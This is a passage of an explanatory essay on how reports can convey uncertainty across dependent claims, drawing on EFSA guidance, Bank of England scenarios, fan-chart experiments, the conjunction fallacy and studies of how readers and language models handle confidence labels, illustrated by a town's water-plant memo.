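EFSA's experts start from the question officials asked, such as whether a pesticide residue is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) argues that officials mainly need to know the range of possible answers and how likely each is. Experts should look for sources of uncertainty in every part of their work and express the combined effect of as many as possible in numbers, but they don't have to quantify each one separately.

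Experts must describe in words any uncertainty they can't include in the overall figure, and report it next to that figure. The figure is then conditional on what they assumed about that uncertainty. For example, they might be 95% certain that a residue is safe, assuming it doesn't react with another chemical that nobody has tested it with. Benford and colleagues also say that measures of evidence and agreement, which make up the IPCC's confidence scale, can help but are not enough alone. They prefer probability because verbal labels are ambiguous and tend to contain value judgments that officials should make.

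Dependence between uncertainties can greatly affect the overall uncertainty, so experts need to identify it and take it into account. When they know little about the dependence, probability bounds analysis can help. Suppose experts are 95% sure that people eat less than 5 mg of a substance a day, and 90% sure that 5 mg a day is harmless. The chance that at least one of these judgments is wrong is at most 15%, so the experts can be at least 85% sure that the substance is harmless at the amounts people eat, however the two uncertainties are correlated. Assuming independence would raise the figure only to 85.5%.

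Another of EFSA's methods applies to conclusions that depend on a series or network of yes/no questions. As an invented example, suppose that officials ask whether a foreign beetle will damage orchards in the next ten years. It has a 30% chance of arriving in fruit and a 20% chance of arriving in timber. If it arrives, it has a 40% chance of surviving the winter, and if it survives, a 60% chance of reaching the orchards. If the two routes are independent, the beetle has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% chance of arriving by at least one of them. The chance of damage is then

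0.44 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 10.6%

But the chances of arrival by both routes may depend on the quality of border inspections. Suppose inspections are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, the chance of arrival is 10% in fruit and 5% in timber, and if they are poor, it is 50% in fruit and 35% in timber. The overall chances are still 30% for fruit and 20% for timber, but the chance that the beetle arrives by at least one route falls to 41%, and the chance of damage falls to 9.8%.

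Experts who know nothing about the inspections can still say that the chance of arrival is between 30% and 50%, which puts the chance of damage between 7% and 12%. That range may be precise enough for officials. The chance that the beetle arrives by both routes is 6% if the routes are independent and 9% if they share inspections, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 20% if the dependence is unknown. Experts can calculate these limits first to see whether the dependence is worth investigating.

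### One label per finding or one figure for the conclusion

The IPCC can't simply adopt EFSA's approach, because its reports serve people making very different decisions. A city choosing the height of a sea wall and a farmer choosing crops use different findings, and no single conclusion's probability would help both. The future climate also depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and the IPCC presents results for several possible emissions paths instead of predicting what governments will do. For extreme outcomes, the IPCC can also describe a *storyline*, a consistent account of how events could unfold, without giving it a probability. Labeling each finding separately also means the label stays with the finding when someone quotes it.

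EFSA's approach suits officials who have one decision to make. It also leaves combining the uncertainties to the people who know how they are related.

A single figure for a whole conclusion often rests on expert judgment, and experts can be as overconfident about the whole as about its parts. The figure also doesn't show which part causes most of the doubt, or how the conclusion should change if one part turns out to be wrong. Benford and colleagues therefore ask experts to describe the main sources of uncertainty and report their methods in full. For example, an official who has just learned that border inspections are poor can use the calculation behind the beetle's 9.8% to work out that the chance of damage is now about 16%, which she couldn't do from the 9.8% alone.

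The council is in much the same position as EFSA's officials, since it will vote once, on whether to build the plant. The memo's author could estimate that building is the right choice with 97% probability if the town grows as forecast and 10% if it doesn't. With a 90% chance of that growth, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 88%. This is higher than the 74% chance that all ten claims are true, because some can be wrong without changing the decision. If household bills rise by 11% instead of less than 10%, claim 8 is false, but the town may still be better off with the plant. A neighbouring town that consults the memo only to learn how much water leak repairs can save would need the label on claim 2, not the 88%.

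## Scenarios as a way to show what goes together

A *scenario* describes one way things could be and gives consistent answers to several uncertain questions. For example, if the town grows slowly, builders also put up fewer homes, and the town collects less in both connection fees and water charges. An overall figure of 88% for the decision doesn't show the council that these outcomes go together.

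A scenario need not describe what its author expects to happen. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) distinguishes unconditional forecasts, which predict what is likely given everything the forecaster knows, from conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under certain assumptions, even unlikely ones. By this definition, scenarios are conditional forecasts.

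In a *sensitivity test*, an analyst changes one input and holds the rest fixed. If the memo's author tests a rise in interest rates this way, the loan costs more but nothing else changes. In a scenario, more expensive mortgages would also slow house-building, so connection fees would fall just as the loan became harder to repay. A *storyline*, like those the IPCC uses for extreme outcomes, is a scenario without a probability.

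### The memo as two scenarios

The memo's author could keep her ten claims and put two paragraphs in front of them:

> The town will probably grow to about 60,000 people by 2040 (90%). In that case, demand will exceed the existing plant's capacity by 2035, and new homes will bring in enough fees and revenue to pay for a second plant. Nearly all the claims below will hold, and the town should build. If the town instead grows to only about 46,000 (10%), the existing plant would be large enough. Connection fees and water revenue would both fall short, and if the town had already built the second plant, fewer households would share the cost of the loan. About eight of the ten claims would be false, and the town should not build.

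These paragraphs use the same probabilities as the earlier calculation. There is a 98% chance that at most one claim is false in the first scenario, and a 91% chance that at least seven are false in the second. The council can also see that slow growth accounts for about three quarters of the 12% chance that building is the wrong choice.

Like conditional labels, the scenarios are also easy to update. Suppose applications for building permits fall for two years, and the council raises its estimate of the chance of slow growth to 30%. Its confidence in each claim should drop to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.18, or 74%, and the chance that building is the right decision should drop from 88% to 71%.

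This arithmetic works only if the two scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A town of 53,000 people would match neither paragraph well, so the author has to say where one scenario ends and the other begins, or add a third. Two scenarios are enough here because one forecast accounts for almost all the dependence between the claims. If household water use were just as uncertain, she would need four scenarios, one for each combination of fast or slow growth with high or low use.

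### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England sets interest rates in the United Kingdom. For decades it published a central forecast surrounded by a *fan chart*, a set of shaded bands that widen into the future to show how far the outcome might differ from the forecast. In July 2023 it announced that Ben Bernanke would review its forecasting, after its forecasts, like those of other central banks, had become much less accurate.

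Bernanke argued that scenarios let policymakers compare the results of different interest-rate policies and test what would happen if they were wrong about how the economy works. Policymakers can also use them to find out how much harm a particular risk would do and take out "insurance" against it. He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios along with its central forecast to help the public predict how it would respond to events. He also recommended giving the central forecast less emphasis and dropping the fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations and attracted little public attention.

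The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 went further than Bernanke had proposed. After a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios without calling any of them central. They differed mainly in the price of energy and in *second-round effects*, which occur when workers seek higher wages and firms raise their prices in response to inflation.

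| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest oil price, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the scenario | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| New second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and lasting |
| Wage growth, mid-2027 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, mid-2027 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Inflation, mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation, mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

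The Bank judged that a larger and longer rise in energy prices would strengthen second-round effects, so the scenario with the highest oil price also has the fastest wage growth. Scenario A combines a short-lived shock with unusually cautious households, who save more and spend less. This makes it hard for firms to raise prices and for workers to win higher pay.

If the Bank had published only a range for each quantity, readers would have seen inflation of 2.9% to 5.6% and wage growth of 3.0% to 4.6%. Someone planning for the worst might have combined the highest inflation with the lowest wage growth, which would cut the buying power of wages by about 2.5% in a year. In Scenario C the cut is about 1%, because wages respond to inflation. The Federal Reserve publishes its projections separately, so readers have to guess which figures belong together.

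Scenarios can share an assumption just as claims can. All three of the Bank's scenarios used the government's existing budget plans and the same path for interest rates, which peaked at 4.2% in 2027. A change in the budget could therefore make all three wrong at once. Because the interest rate path is the same, the Bank responds no more strongly in Scenario C, where inflation rises above 6%, than in Scenario A. The report dealt with this separately by applying simple policy rules, which gave much higher rates in Scenario C.

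Bell, Chavaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, give an example in which a rise in demand would add two percentage points to inflation over two years, but the central bank halves the increase by raising interest rates. They suggest presenting a scenario both with and without the central bank's response. The memo's author could do the same for slow growth, since a council that saw permits falling might postpone the plant.

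Their review covers 25 central banks and appeared in the quarterly journal of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. About 45% of the banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the Covid-19 pandemic. Fan charts were more common, at almost 75%.

Bell and colleagues explain that a fan chart can't show what causes a risk and works badly when the future could take one of several distinct paths. In 2020, for example, nobody knew whether a vaccine would arrive in time, and a forecast halfway between the two possibilities would have described neither. The memo's average of one false claim is misleading in the same way. Scenarios can also separate causes that look alike in a single chart. Inflation rises both when households save less than expected and when productivity grows slowly, but economic output is much higher in the first case.

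Choosing scenarios is hard. Central banks seldom present more than one or two at a time, so their choice can draw attention to one risk and away from another that matters as much. A scenario close to the forecast is more likely to come true but adds little information, and a severe one can seem too unlikely to matter.

### Checking what a set of scenarios covers

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, introduced a method for checking whether a set of scenarios covers the main risks. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, applied it to Scenarios A, B and C after the Bank had published them. The procedure, called *scenario synthesis*, is as follows:

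1. Choose a *reference distribution*, a separate estimate of how likely each outcome is. The Bank's staff used a survey of British firms about inflation one year ahead.
2. Turn each scenario's single path into a distribution, with probabilities for outcomes above and below the path.
3. Mix the scenarios' distributions, giving each a weight. The weights must add up to 1.
4. Find the weights that make the mixture as similar as possible to the reference distribution.
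5. Measure how much of the reference distribution the best mixture covers, then leave out a scenario and repeat.

The mixture in step 3 is

*f*(*y*) = *w*_A × *p*_A(*y*) + *w*_B × *p*_B(*y*) + *w*_C × *p*_C(*y*)

where *y* is the inflation rate, *p*_A(*y*) is how likely Scenario A makes that rate, and *w*_A is the weight on Scenario A. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that firms see a 30% chance of inflation above 4%, that Scenario B gives it a 10% chance, and that Scenario C gives it a 90% chance. A mixture with a quarter of its weight on C matches the firms' view, because 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. The real method matches the whole distribution instead of one probability.

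To measure similarity, Adrian and colleagues use the formula

∫ *f*(*y*) × *p*(*y*) / [*f*(*y*) + *p*(*y*)] d*y*

where *p*(*y*) is the reference distribution. Imagine that someone sees an inflation rate drawn from one of the two distributions and has to guess which. If she guesses each one with the probability that the evidence supports, the formula gives her chance of being wrong. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions are identical.

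Brignone and colleagues found that the best mixture put nearly two thirds of the weight on Scenario B, one third on C and almost none on A. It covered 99% of the risks firms saw, meaning an inflation rate drawn from the firms' distribution would look consistent with the mixture 99 times in 100. Without Scenario C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%. These figures apply to parts of the distribution between its 10th and 90th percentiles, so they don't show how well the scenarios cover the most extreme outcomes.

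Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that the weights are not generally probabilities, so Scenario A's low weight doesn't necessarily mean it had almost no chance of happening. A scenario can receive little weight because it resembles another, and A and B differ by only 0.3 percentage points on inflation in mid-2027. The weights equal probabilities if all the distributions come from the same model and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. The memo's two scenarios meet this condition, but the Bank's three don't, since oil could peak at $120 a barrel or at $90.

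The weights also depend heavily on the reference distribution. Adrian and colleagues tested the method on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had written in December 2007, the month a severe recession began. The "credit crunch" scenario received a weight of 24% when the reference was an assessment by the New York Fed, which implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink. It received 1% when the reference was a survey of professional forecasters, which implied a 7% chance. Even the best mixture didn't match the New York Fed's assessment well, because the scenarios were too mild. Someone using the method at the time could have noticed that gap, but only if they had chosen the more pessimistic reference.

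The Bank's exercise treated inflation and interest rates separately. This is an important limitation, because the main advantage of a scenario is that it gives values for several quantities at once. A set of scenarios could cover the likely ranges of both inflation and interest rates but pair the values wrongly. In July 2026, Brignone and colleagues said that staff were extending the method to cover inflation, growth and interest rates together.

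Adrian and colleagues had already tried it with growth and inflation, using Federal Reserve scenarios from December 2018. The best mixture overlapped with the reference distribution by 96% for growth alone, but by only 80% for growth and inflation together. The weight on a scenario in which foreign economies slowed rose from 17% to 38%, because that scenario combined weaker growth with lower inflation. However, the reference distributions for growth and inflation came separately, so the researchers had to link them with a Gaussian copula, which assumes, as with the ice sheets, that the link fades at the extremes. The test therefore measures how well the scenarios match an assumed dependence, which could be wrong.

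### The case for a central forecast

Alan Taylor sits on the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate. In a June speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), he defended the central forecast that the April report had left out. He accepted that scenarios help people understand risks, but argued that they can't replace a view of what is most likely. He said households and investors need such a view to interpret news, and if the Bank doesn't supply one, others will.

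He also argued that every scenario departs from some central case, whether or not the Bank publishes it. To write a scenario with unusually high energy prices, someone must first decide what would be usual. The central case would therefore be an assumption shared by the whole set, and a mistake in it can distort every scenario. If the report left it out, the scenarios would still depend on it, but readers would find that harder to notice.

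Taylor supplied the missing forecast himself. His Scenario T combined market prices for energy with the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects, and it fell between A and B. He then arranged the scenarios in a grid:

| Energy prices | No new second-round effects | Usual judgement | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow market prices | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
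| Rise sharply | | | C |

Scenario M came from another committee member, Megan Greene. In the Bank's own three scenarios, which lie on the diagonal, energy prices and second-round effects change together, so a reader can't work out how much of the extra inflation in Scenario C comes from each. Taylor plotted all nine combinations, and they differed little from the diagonal in the first year but more in the second and third.

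This is a fair criticism of the April report, but it doesn't mean the Bank should have given all nine combinations equal prominence. Taylor accepted that the diagonal might be "not a choice but an inevitability" if expensive energy triggers second-round effects. The empty corners of the grid would then be unlikely combinations. An author who wants to show what goes together should publish the likely combinations, and add a sensitivity test if readers also need to know what each cause contributes.

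Those who prefer to publish only scenarios argue that a central forecast can suggest knowledge that nobody has. The Bank of Canada took this position in April 2025, when it published two scenarios for US trade policy and no baseline. According to Adrian and colleagues, it did so because trade policy was so uncertain that any single forecast would have been falsely precise. Taylor would reply that people will still ask which outcome the bank thinks is more likely. The disagreement is smaller for the memo because its first scenario is also its central forecast, so the council gets both the most likely outcome and a description of what happens if that forecast is wrong.

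### What people learn from fan charts

Taylor also defended the fan chart, saying it reminds people that forecasts are fragile. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the first part of the study, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts saw several kinds of inflation chart. Half the public participants thought that a plain line showed little uncertainty, although it contains no information about uncertainty. Fan charts performed best overall, because most people could read both the forecast and the chance of other outcomes from them.

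The second part tested how people react when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Participants saw past inflation and made their own predictions. They then saw a central bank's forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the actual inflation rate for the first year, which differed from the forecast, and finally saw an updated forecast. The researchers measured how far each participant's prediction was from the bank's.

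Before anyone saw an error, people who had seen the fan chart were 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those who had seen the line. After a large error in which inflation rose away from its expected path, the fan chart group was 0.25 points closer. People who know from the start that a forecast may be wrong seem less likely to abandon it after a mistake. The fan chart's advantage was no longer statistically significant once participants had seen the updated forecast.

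People in the study were also overconfident. When asked for a range that would almost certainly include the true inflation rate, most gave one narrower than the range covering the middle half of past values. Fan charts made people's ranges somewhat wider, especially when the bands covered 90% of outcomes instead of 70%.

The abstract lists 1,600 participants for the second part, but the main text describes 1,600 observations from people who each completed the task twice, which would mean about 800 people. This doesn't affect the main result, which also held when the researchers used only each person's first attempt.

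McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios. They note in a footnote that this version of the paper doesn't explore them, although the appendix includes questions written for scenario charts. Their experiment is therefore a reason to hesitate before dropping fan charts, but it doesn't show that fan charts work better than scenarios. Each participant also saw a chart of inflation alone, so the results don't show whether people would understand how inflation and wages go together.

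### How detail makes a story convincing

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a reason to be wary of scenarios in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

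They found it among professional forecasters too. At a conference in 1982, some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension. The invasion gave people a cause they could picture, and their average estimate for the longer story was more than three times as high even though it required more to happen.

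A scenario in the memo could mislead the council in the same way. Suppose the author attributes slow growth to the closure of the town's largest factory, which would be the cause in 40% of slow-growth cases. The scenario's probability is then 10% × 40%, or 4%. If she adds that a second employer also closes, which would happen in a quarter of those cases, the probability falls to 1%. But a council member who can picture the closed factory may think this story is more likely than the plain statement that the town will grow slowly.

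M. Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this objection to energy forecasting in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). They argued that detailed scenarios tend to make people overconfident, although many analysts write them to broaden people's view of the future. Detail makes a scenario seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. A council that has read about the factory may forget that high house prices could also slow the town's growth.

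One reply is that a scenario can describe a broad condition instead of a detailed chain of events. The memo's second scenario includes every way the town could grow slowly, so it keeps its full 10%. The author can mention the factory closure as an example, as long as she attaches the probability to slow growth and not to the closure. Adrian and colleagues make a similar point about central banks, whose assumptions can describe a broad condition such as "financial stress is high" even if the published chart shows only one path.

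Details that follow closely from a scenario's main assumption also lower its probability only slightly. The chance that the town grows and connection fees pay for a third of the construction is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%, close to the 90% chance of growth alone. But small reductions add up, so the ten claims have only a 74% chance of all being true. A scenario's label should therefore apply to its main assumption, and the author should say separately how likely the consequences are.

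Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defended a different approach in *Storylines* (2018). Scientists who write a storyline try to understand what would drive its events and how plausible those drivers are, rather than estimate how likely the whole story is. For example, they may not know how often a certain kind of storm will occur but still be able to work out how much more rain it would bring in a warmer climate. Shepherd and colleagues argued that people respond more readily to events than to probabilities, and that planners can start from a weak point, such as a low bridge, and ask what would flood it.

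Working backward partly answers Morgan and Keith, because it encourages people to look for several routes to the same outcome. The memo's author could start with a half-empty plant in 2040 and ask how the town might get there. Slow growth and lower household water use are two possible routes. But leaving out the probability doesn't prevent the conjunction fallacy. Readers can still judge how likely the story is, and vivid details may influence that judgment more when there is no number to compare it with.

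The wording of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group about a health survey of men. When asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. An author could likewise write that out of 100 towns like this one, ten would grow slowly, four of them because a factory closed. None of these experiments used scenarios from a central bank or a long report, so the size of the effect in those settings is unknown.

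### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published scenarios for future emissions without saying how likely each was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001) that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is. He argued that if experts don't supply them, people who know less will guess. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, while future emissions depend on political and economic choices that people have yet to make.

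Institutions still differ on whether to give scenarios probabilities. Adrian and colleagues report that commercial forecasting firms often do, because clients want a single measure of risk, while most central banks don't. Staff at the New York Fed used judgement to weight their scenarios and combined them into a full distribution, but only in an internal document. Taylor suggested that the Bank of England could publish guidance about the probabilities of its scenarios. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people tend to assume the middle of three scenarios is the central one.

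The argument about human choices has some force in the town's case. Builders may put up more homes if they know that a second plant is coming, so the chance of fast growth could depend on the council's vote. The author would then need one probability of growth if the town builds and another if it doesn't. These are harder to estimate but still meaningful, and the council can't decide sensibly without some view of how its choice would affect growth.

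Leaving out the probabilities could also change the decision. The memo's two scenarios take up about the same space, so a reader who saw no numbers might treat them as equally likely. Her confidence in each claim would then be 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 58% instead of 90%. Suppose an unneeded plant would waste $30 million, and not building a needed one would mean buying $20 million of water from the neighbouring town. With even odds, the expected loss is $15 million from building and $10 million from not building, so she would vote against the plant. With a 10% chance of slow growth, the expected losses are $3 million and $18 million, so she would vote for it.

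These costs also show how precise the probability needs to be. If *q* is the chance of slow growth, building is the better choice when

30 × *q* < 20 × (1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is below 40%. An author who isn't sure whether the chance is 5% or 20% can still advise the council to build. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, she should say so, because the decision then depends on a probability that she can't estimate well enough.

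## What readers can use, and how a report can show it

Information about how claims depend on one another helps the council only if members notice it and interpret it correctly. Experiments on people who read AI-written answers give some reason to doubt that members will do either.

### How people respond to confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a medicine. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw a sign of the system's confidence or its sources. People who saw a high-confidence sign rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence sign. The gap wasn't significantly different for a version of the sign that gave the confidence as 85% or 30%. A drop from 85% to 30% should matter much more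 than this to someone deciding how much of a medicine to take.

Part of the problem may be that readers don't agree on what the number means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The first two meanings give different numbers for the memo, because on average 90% of its claims are true but the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. A report should say in a sentence what its percentages refer to.

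Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing uncertainty in an AI system's answers. They had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a system that got half of them wrong. One group saw only the system's answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. The fourth saw a diagram that linked the main claim of each answer to the arguments for and against it, with a score on each.

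None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. All four groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time. The shaded words made people agree with the system somewhat more often (73%, compared with 67% for people who saw only the answers). The diagram made people check outside sources less often. They opened the system's links in 32% of cases and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw only the answers.

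The diagram is the closest thing in these studies to a display of how claims are connected, so the drop in checking is a warning for anyone who wants to add such a display to a report. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of looking things up. But people who saw it searched the web in 34% of cases when the system was wrong and in 16% when it was right, so they may have cut back mostly where a search was less necessary. They still didn't get more questions right.

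### Finding what to check in a long text

In *U-Lens*, a study of longer texts, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to read three AI-written texts each and mark anything that seemed doubtful. People marked single words, sentences and whole passages, as well as relations between statements. One reader noticed that a text said something was first detected in 1968 after saying that people had observed it in 1054. Either sentence might look fine by itself, so separate labels could easily miss the conflict.

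Mei and colleagues then built a system, also called U-Lens, that marks doubtful passages and conflicts between statements, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen people used it on one text and used a simpler display on another, which labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They had to prepare the text for a teammate and could check only five items.

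| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. (The averages for checks are possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so two people's records may be missing.) U-Lens mainly helped people choose what to check and describe what was still uncertain. There is less evidence that it helped them decide what was true.

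The participants were all between 18 and 26. The study compared two complete interfaces, so it can't show how much marking relations contributed. U-Lens looks for statements that conflict, so it might have found no relation to mark among the memo's ten claims, which are consistent with each other but risky because they all depend on one forecast.

However, eight of the 18 participants commented that the explanations contained too much or overlapped, and six worried that their reading became fragmented. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, there was no way he would check it. Similarly, a council member might take a report's list of assumptions to be complete and not look for others.

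### How rewriting changes certainty

An AI system may summarise and rewrite a claim several times before a reader sees the claim's label. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a statement when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

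The researchers had five models rewrite single sentences, and another model judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. (This judge agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical person did, although people often disagreed with one another.) Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of rewrites changed the certainty. The results were worst when models rewrote scientific findings as news, and two models changed the certainty in about 75% of those rewrites. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

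For radiology sentences, the changes built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Belem and colleagues also tested models on whole abstracts of academic papers, which are more like a report. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Nobody has yet compared these measurements with human judgments.

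Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same level of certainty, the rate of changes in certainty in news rewriting fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which removes the bias on average but leaves many individual sentences wrong.

The study didn't examine conditions such as "if the town grows as forecast", but a model that drops "may" could plausibly drop an "if" too. Suppose an agent's notes contain "If the town grows as forecast, water revenue will cover the loan (98%)", but the final report has only "Water revenue will cover the loan (98%)". The label is 8 points too high, and the reader can't see that the claim depends on the forecast. It would be safer for the agent to store each claim's label and condition in a separate record, and for an ordinary program to insert them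 after the last rewrite.

Numbers are also safer than words in such a record. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models assign higher probabilities to probability words than people usually do. If one agent writes "unlikely" and another turns the word back into a number, the number may be too high.

### Can a model tell which of its claims depend on one another?

An author could ask the AI system which claims would fail together. Models can attempt the part of this question that is about the text. For the deducibility graphs described earlier, Rubin-Toles and colleagues told GPT-4o to include connections that the text didn't mention, and even ones based on wrong reasoning. Mo and colleagues used nearly the same instructions.

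The graph can contain only the claims on the list. If someone gave the model the memo's ten claims, it might draw one arrow from the loan repayments to household bills and little else, because most of the claims don't follow from one another. The population forecast has to be on the list as an eleventh item before the model can draw the ten arrows that matter, from the forecast to each of the other claims.

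Models are worse at the other part of the question, which is describing how their own conclusions might have come out differently. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can summarise the range of answers it would give if asked the same question many times. An ideal summary might be "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille". To score a summary with their measure, SelfReflect, they sampled 50 answers from the model and hid a word in a further answer. A second model guessed the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading the summary. A summary scores better when the two sets of guesses are closer.

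On a scale where lower is better, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 91 when it gave its usual answer. It scored 96 when it reasoned about possible answers and then summarised them, and 84 when it generated 20 answers and then summarised those. Generating answers first also worked best for nearly all the other models, including four trained to reason at length.

These models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers. But describing how ten claims would vary together is harder than describing the range of one answer, so a model's unaided description deserves little trust until someone tests it. The results also suggest that generating many versions and looking at them is a better method.

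### Running the whole report many times

The sampling methods described earlier generate several responses and score each claim separately. The same responses can also show which claims change together:

1. Run the research agent from the beginning many times, with new searches each time, so that it can make different choices early on.
2. After each run, ask the agent the same fixed questions, with its own notes in view. For the memo, these would be whether each of the ten claims is true and what population the agent assumed for 2040.
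3. Record the answers in a table with one row for each run.
4. For each pair of claims, count how often both changed, and compare this with what independence would predict.
5. Look for a source or assumption that the unusual runs have in common.

The fixed questions avoid two problems with having a program compare the finished reports directly. A claim in one long text may be split, merged or restated in another, as *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out. A report can also leave out the northern pipe, which is different from concluding that the town won't need it.

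The following results are purely illustrative. They show three of the claims in 100 imagined runs:

| Population assumed for 2040 | Demand exceeds capacity (claim 1) | Revenue covers the loan (claim 7) | New northern pipe (claim 9) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82 |
| 60,000 | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| 60,000 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 46,000 | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| 46,000 | No | No | No | 7 |

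The agent affirmed the three claims in 90, 88 and 87 runs, so their separate scores would look similar. If the claims varied independently, it would affirm all three in about 69 runs and reject all three in about one run out of 640. Instead, it affirmed all three in 82 runs and rejected all three in seven. The first column shows why the claims varied together.

*SeSE* (2025) uses a procedure close to this one. It links each claim in a long text to the sampled responses that imply it, but uses those links to score each claim separately. Extending the method to pairs of claims would need no more samples.

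The number of runs matters because informative runs are rare. If the agent assumes slow growth in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance that it never does so in 20 runs. A more efficient approach is to set the assumption in advance. The author could run the agent ten times with a population of 60,000 and ten times with 46,000, and see which claims change. This works only for assumptions she has already thought of, while free sampling can reveal others.

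Samples from one model share that model's blind spots. If the planning office's forecast is at the top of every search, the agent will use 60,000 in all 100 runs. The claims that rely on it will never change together, so the table will make them look both certain and independent. *DECK* (2026) calls such errors "entrenched", such as a common misconception that a model repeats confidently in every sample. For the same reason, the shares in the table aren't probabilities about the town. Slow growth in 10 of 100 runs means that the agent chose a lower forecast 10 times, while the chance of slow growth depends on births, jobs and house prices.

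Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. The author may learn more by changing what the agent can find, for example by blocking the planning office's documents and everything that repeats them. If the agent then produces a very different population estimate, she knows how much of the memo depended on that source.

### The memo on one page

The first page of the memo could put all this together for the council:

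> There is about an 88% chance that building the second plant is the right decision. The main doubt is population growth. All ten claims assume that the town will have about 60,000 people by 2040, which is 90% likely. If it has only about 46,000, most of the claims are probably false and the town should not build. The percentages also assume that households keep using as much water as now (claims 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10) and that interest rates stay near today's level (claims 7, 8 and 10). The population figure comes from the regional planning office, and a newspaper, a consultant, a bank and an encyclopedia repeat it. One engineer's survey supplied both the leakage figure in claim 2 and the pipe measurements in claim 9. If applications for building permits fall for two years, the chance of growth and every overall label should be lowered. If household water use falls or interest rates rise,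 the claims that depend on them should be rechecked. If the survey is faulty, claims 2 and 9 should be rechecked. If any claim proves false and nobody knows why, the others should be lowered to about 32%.

The claims would follow with two labels each. Four of them would look like this:

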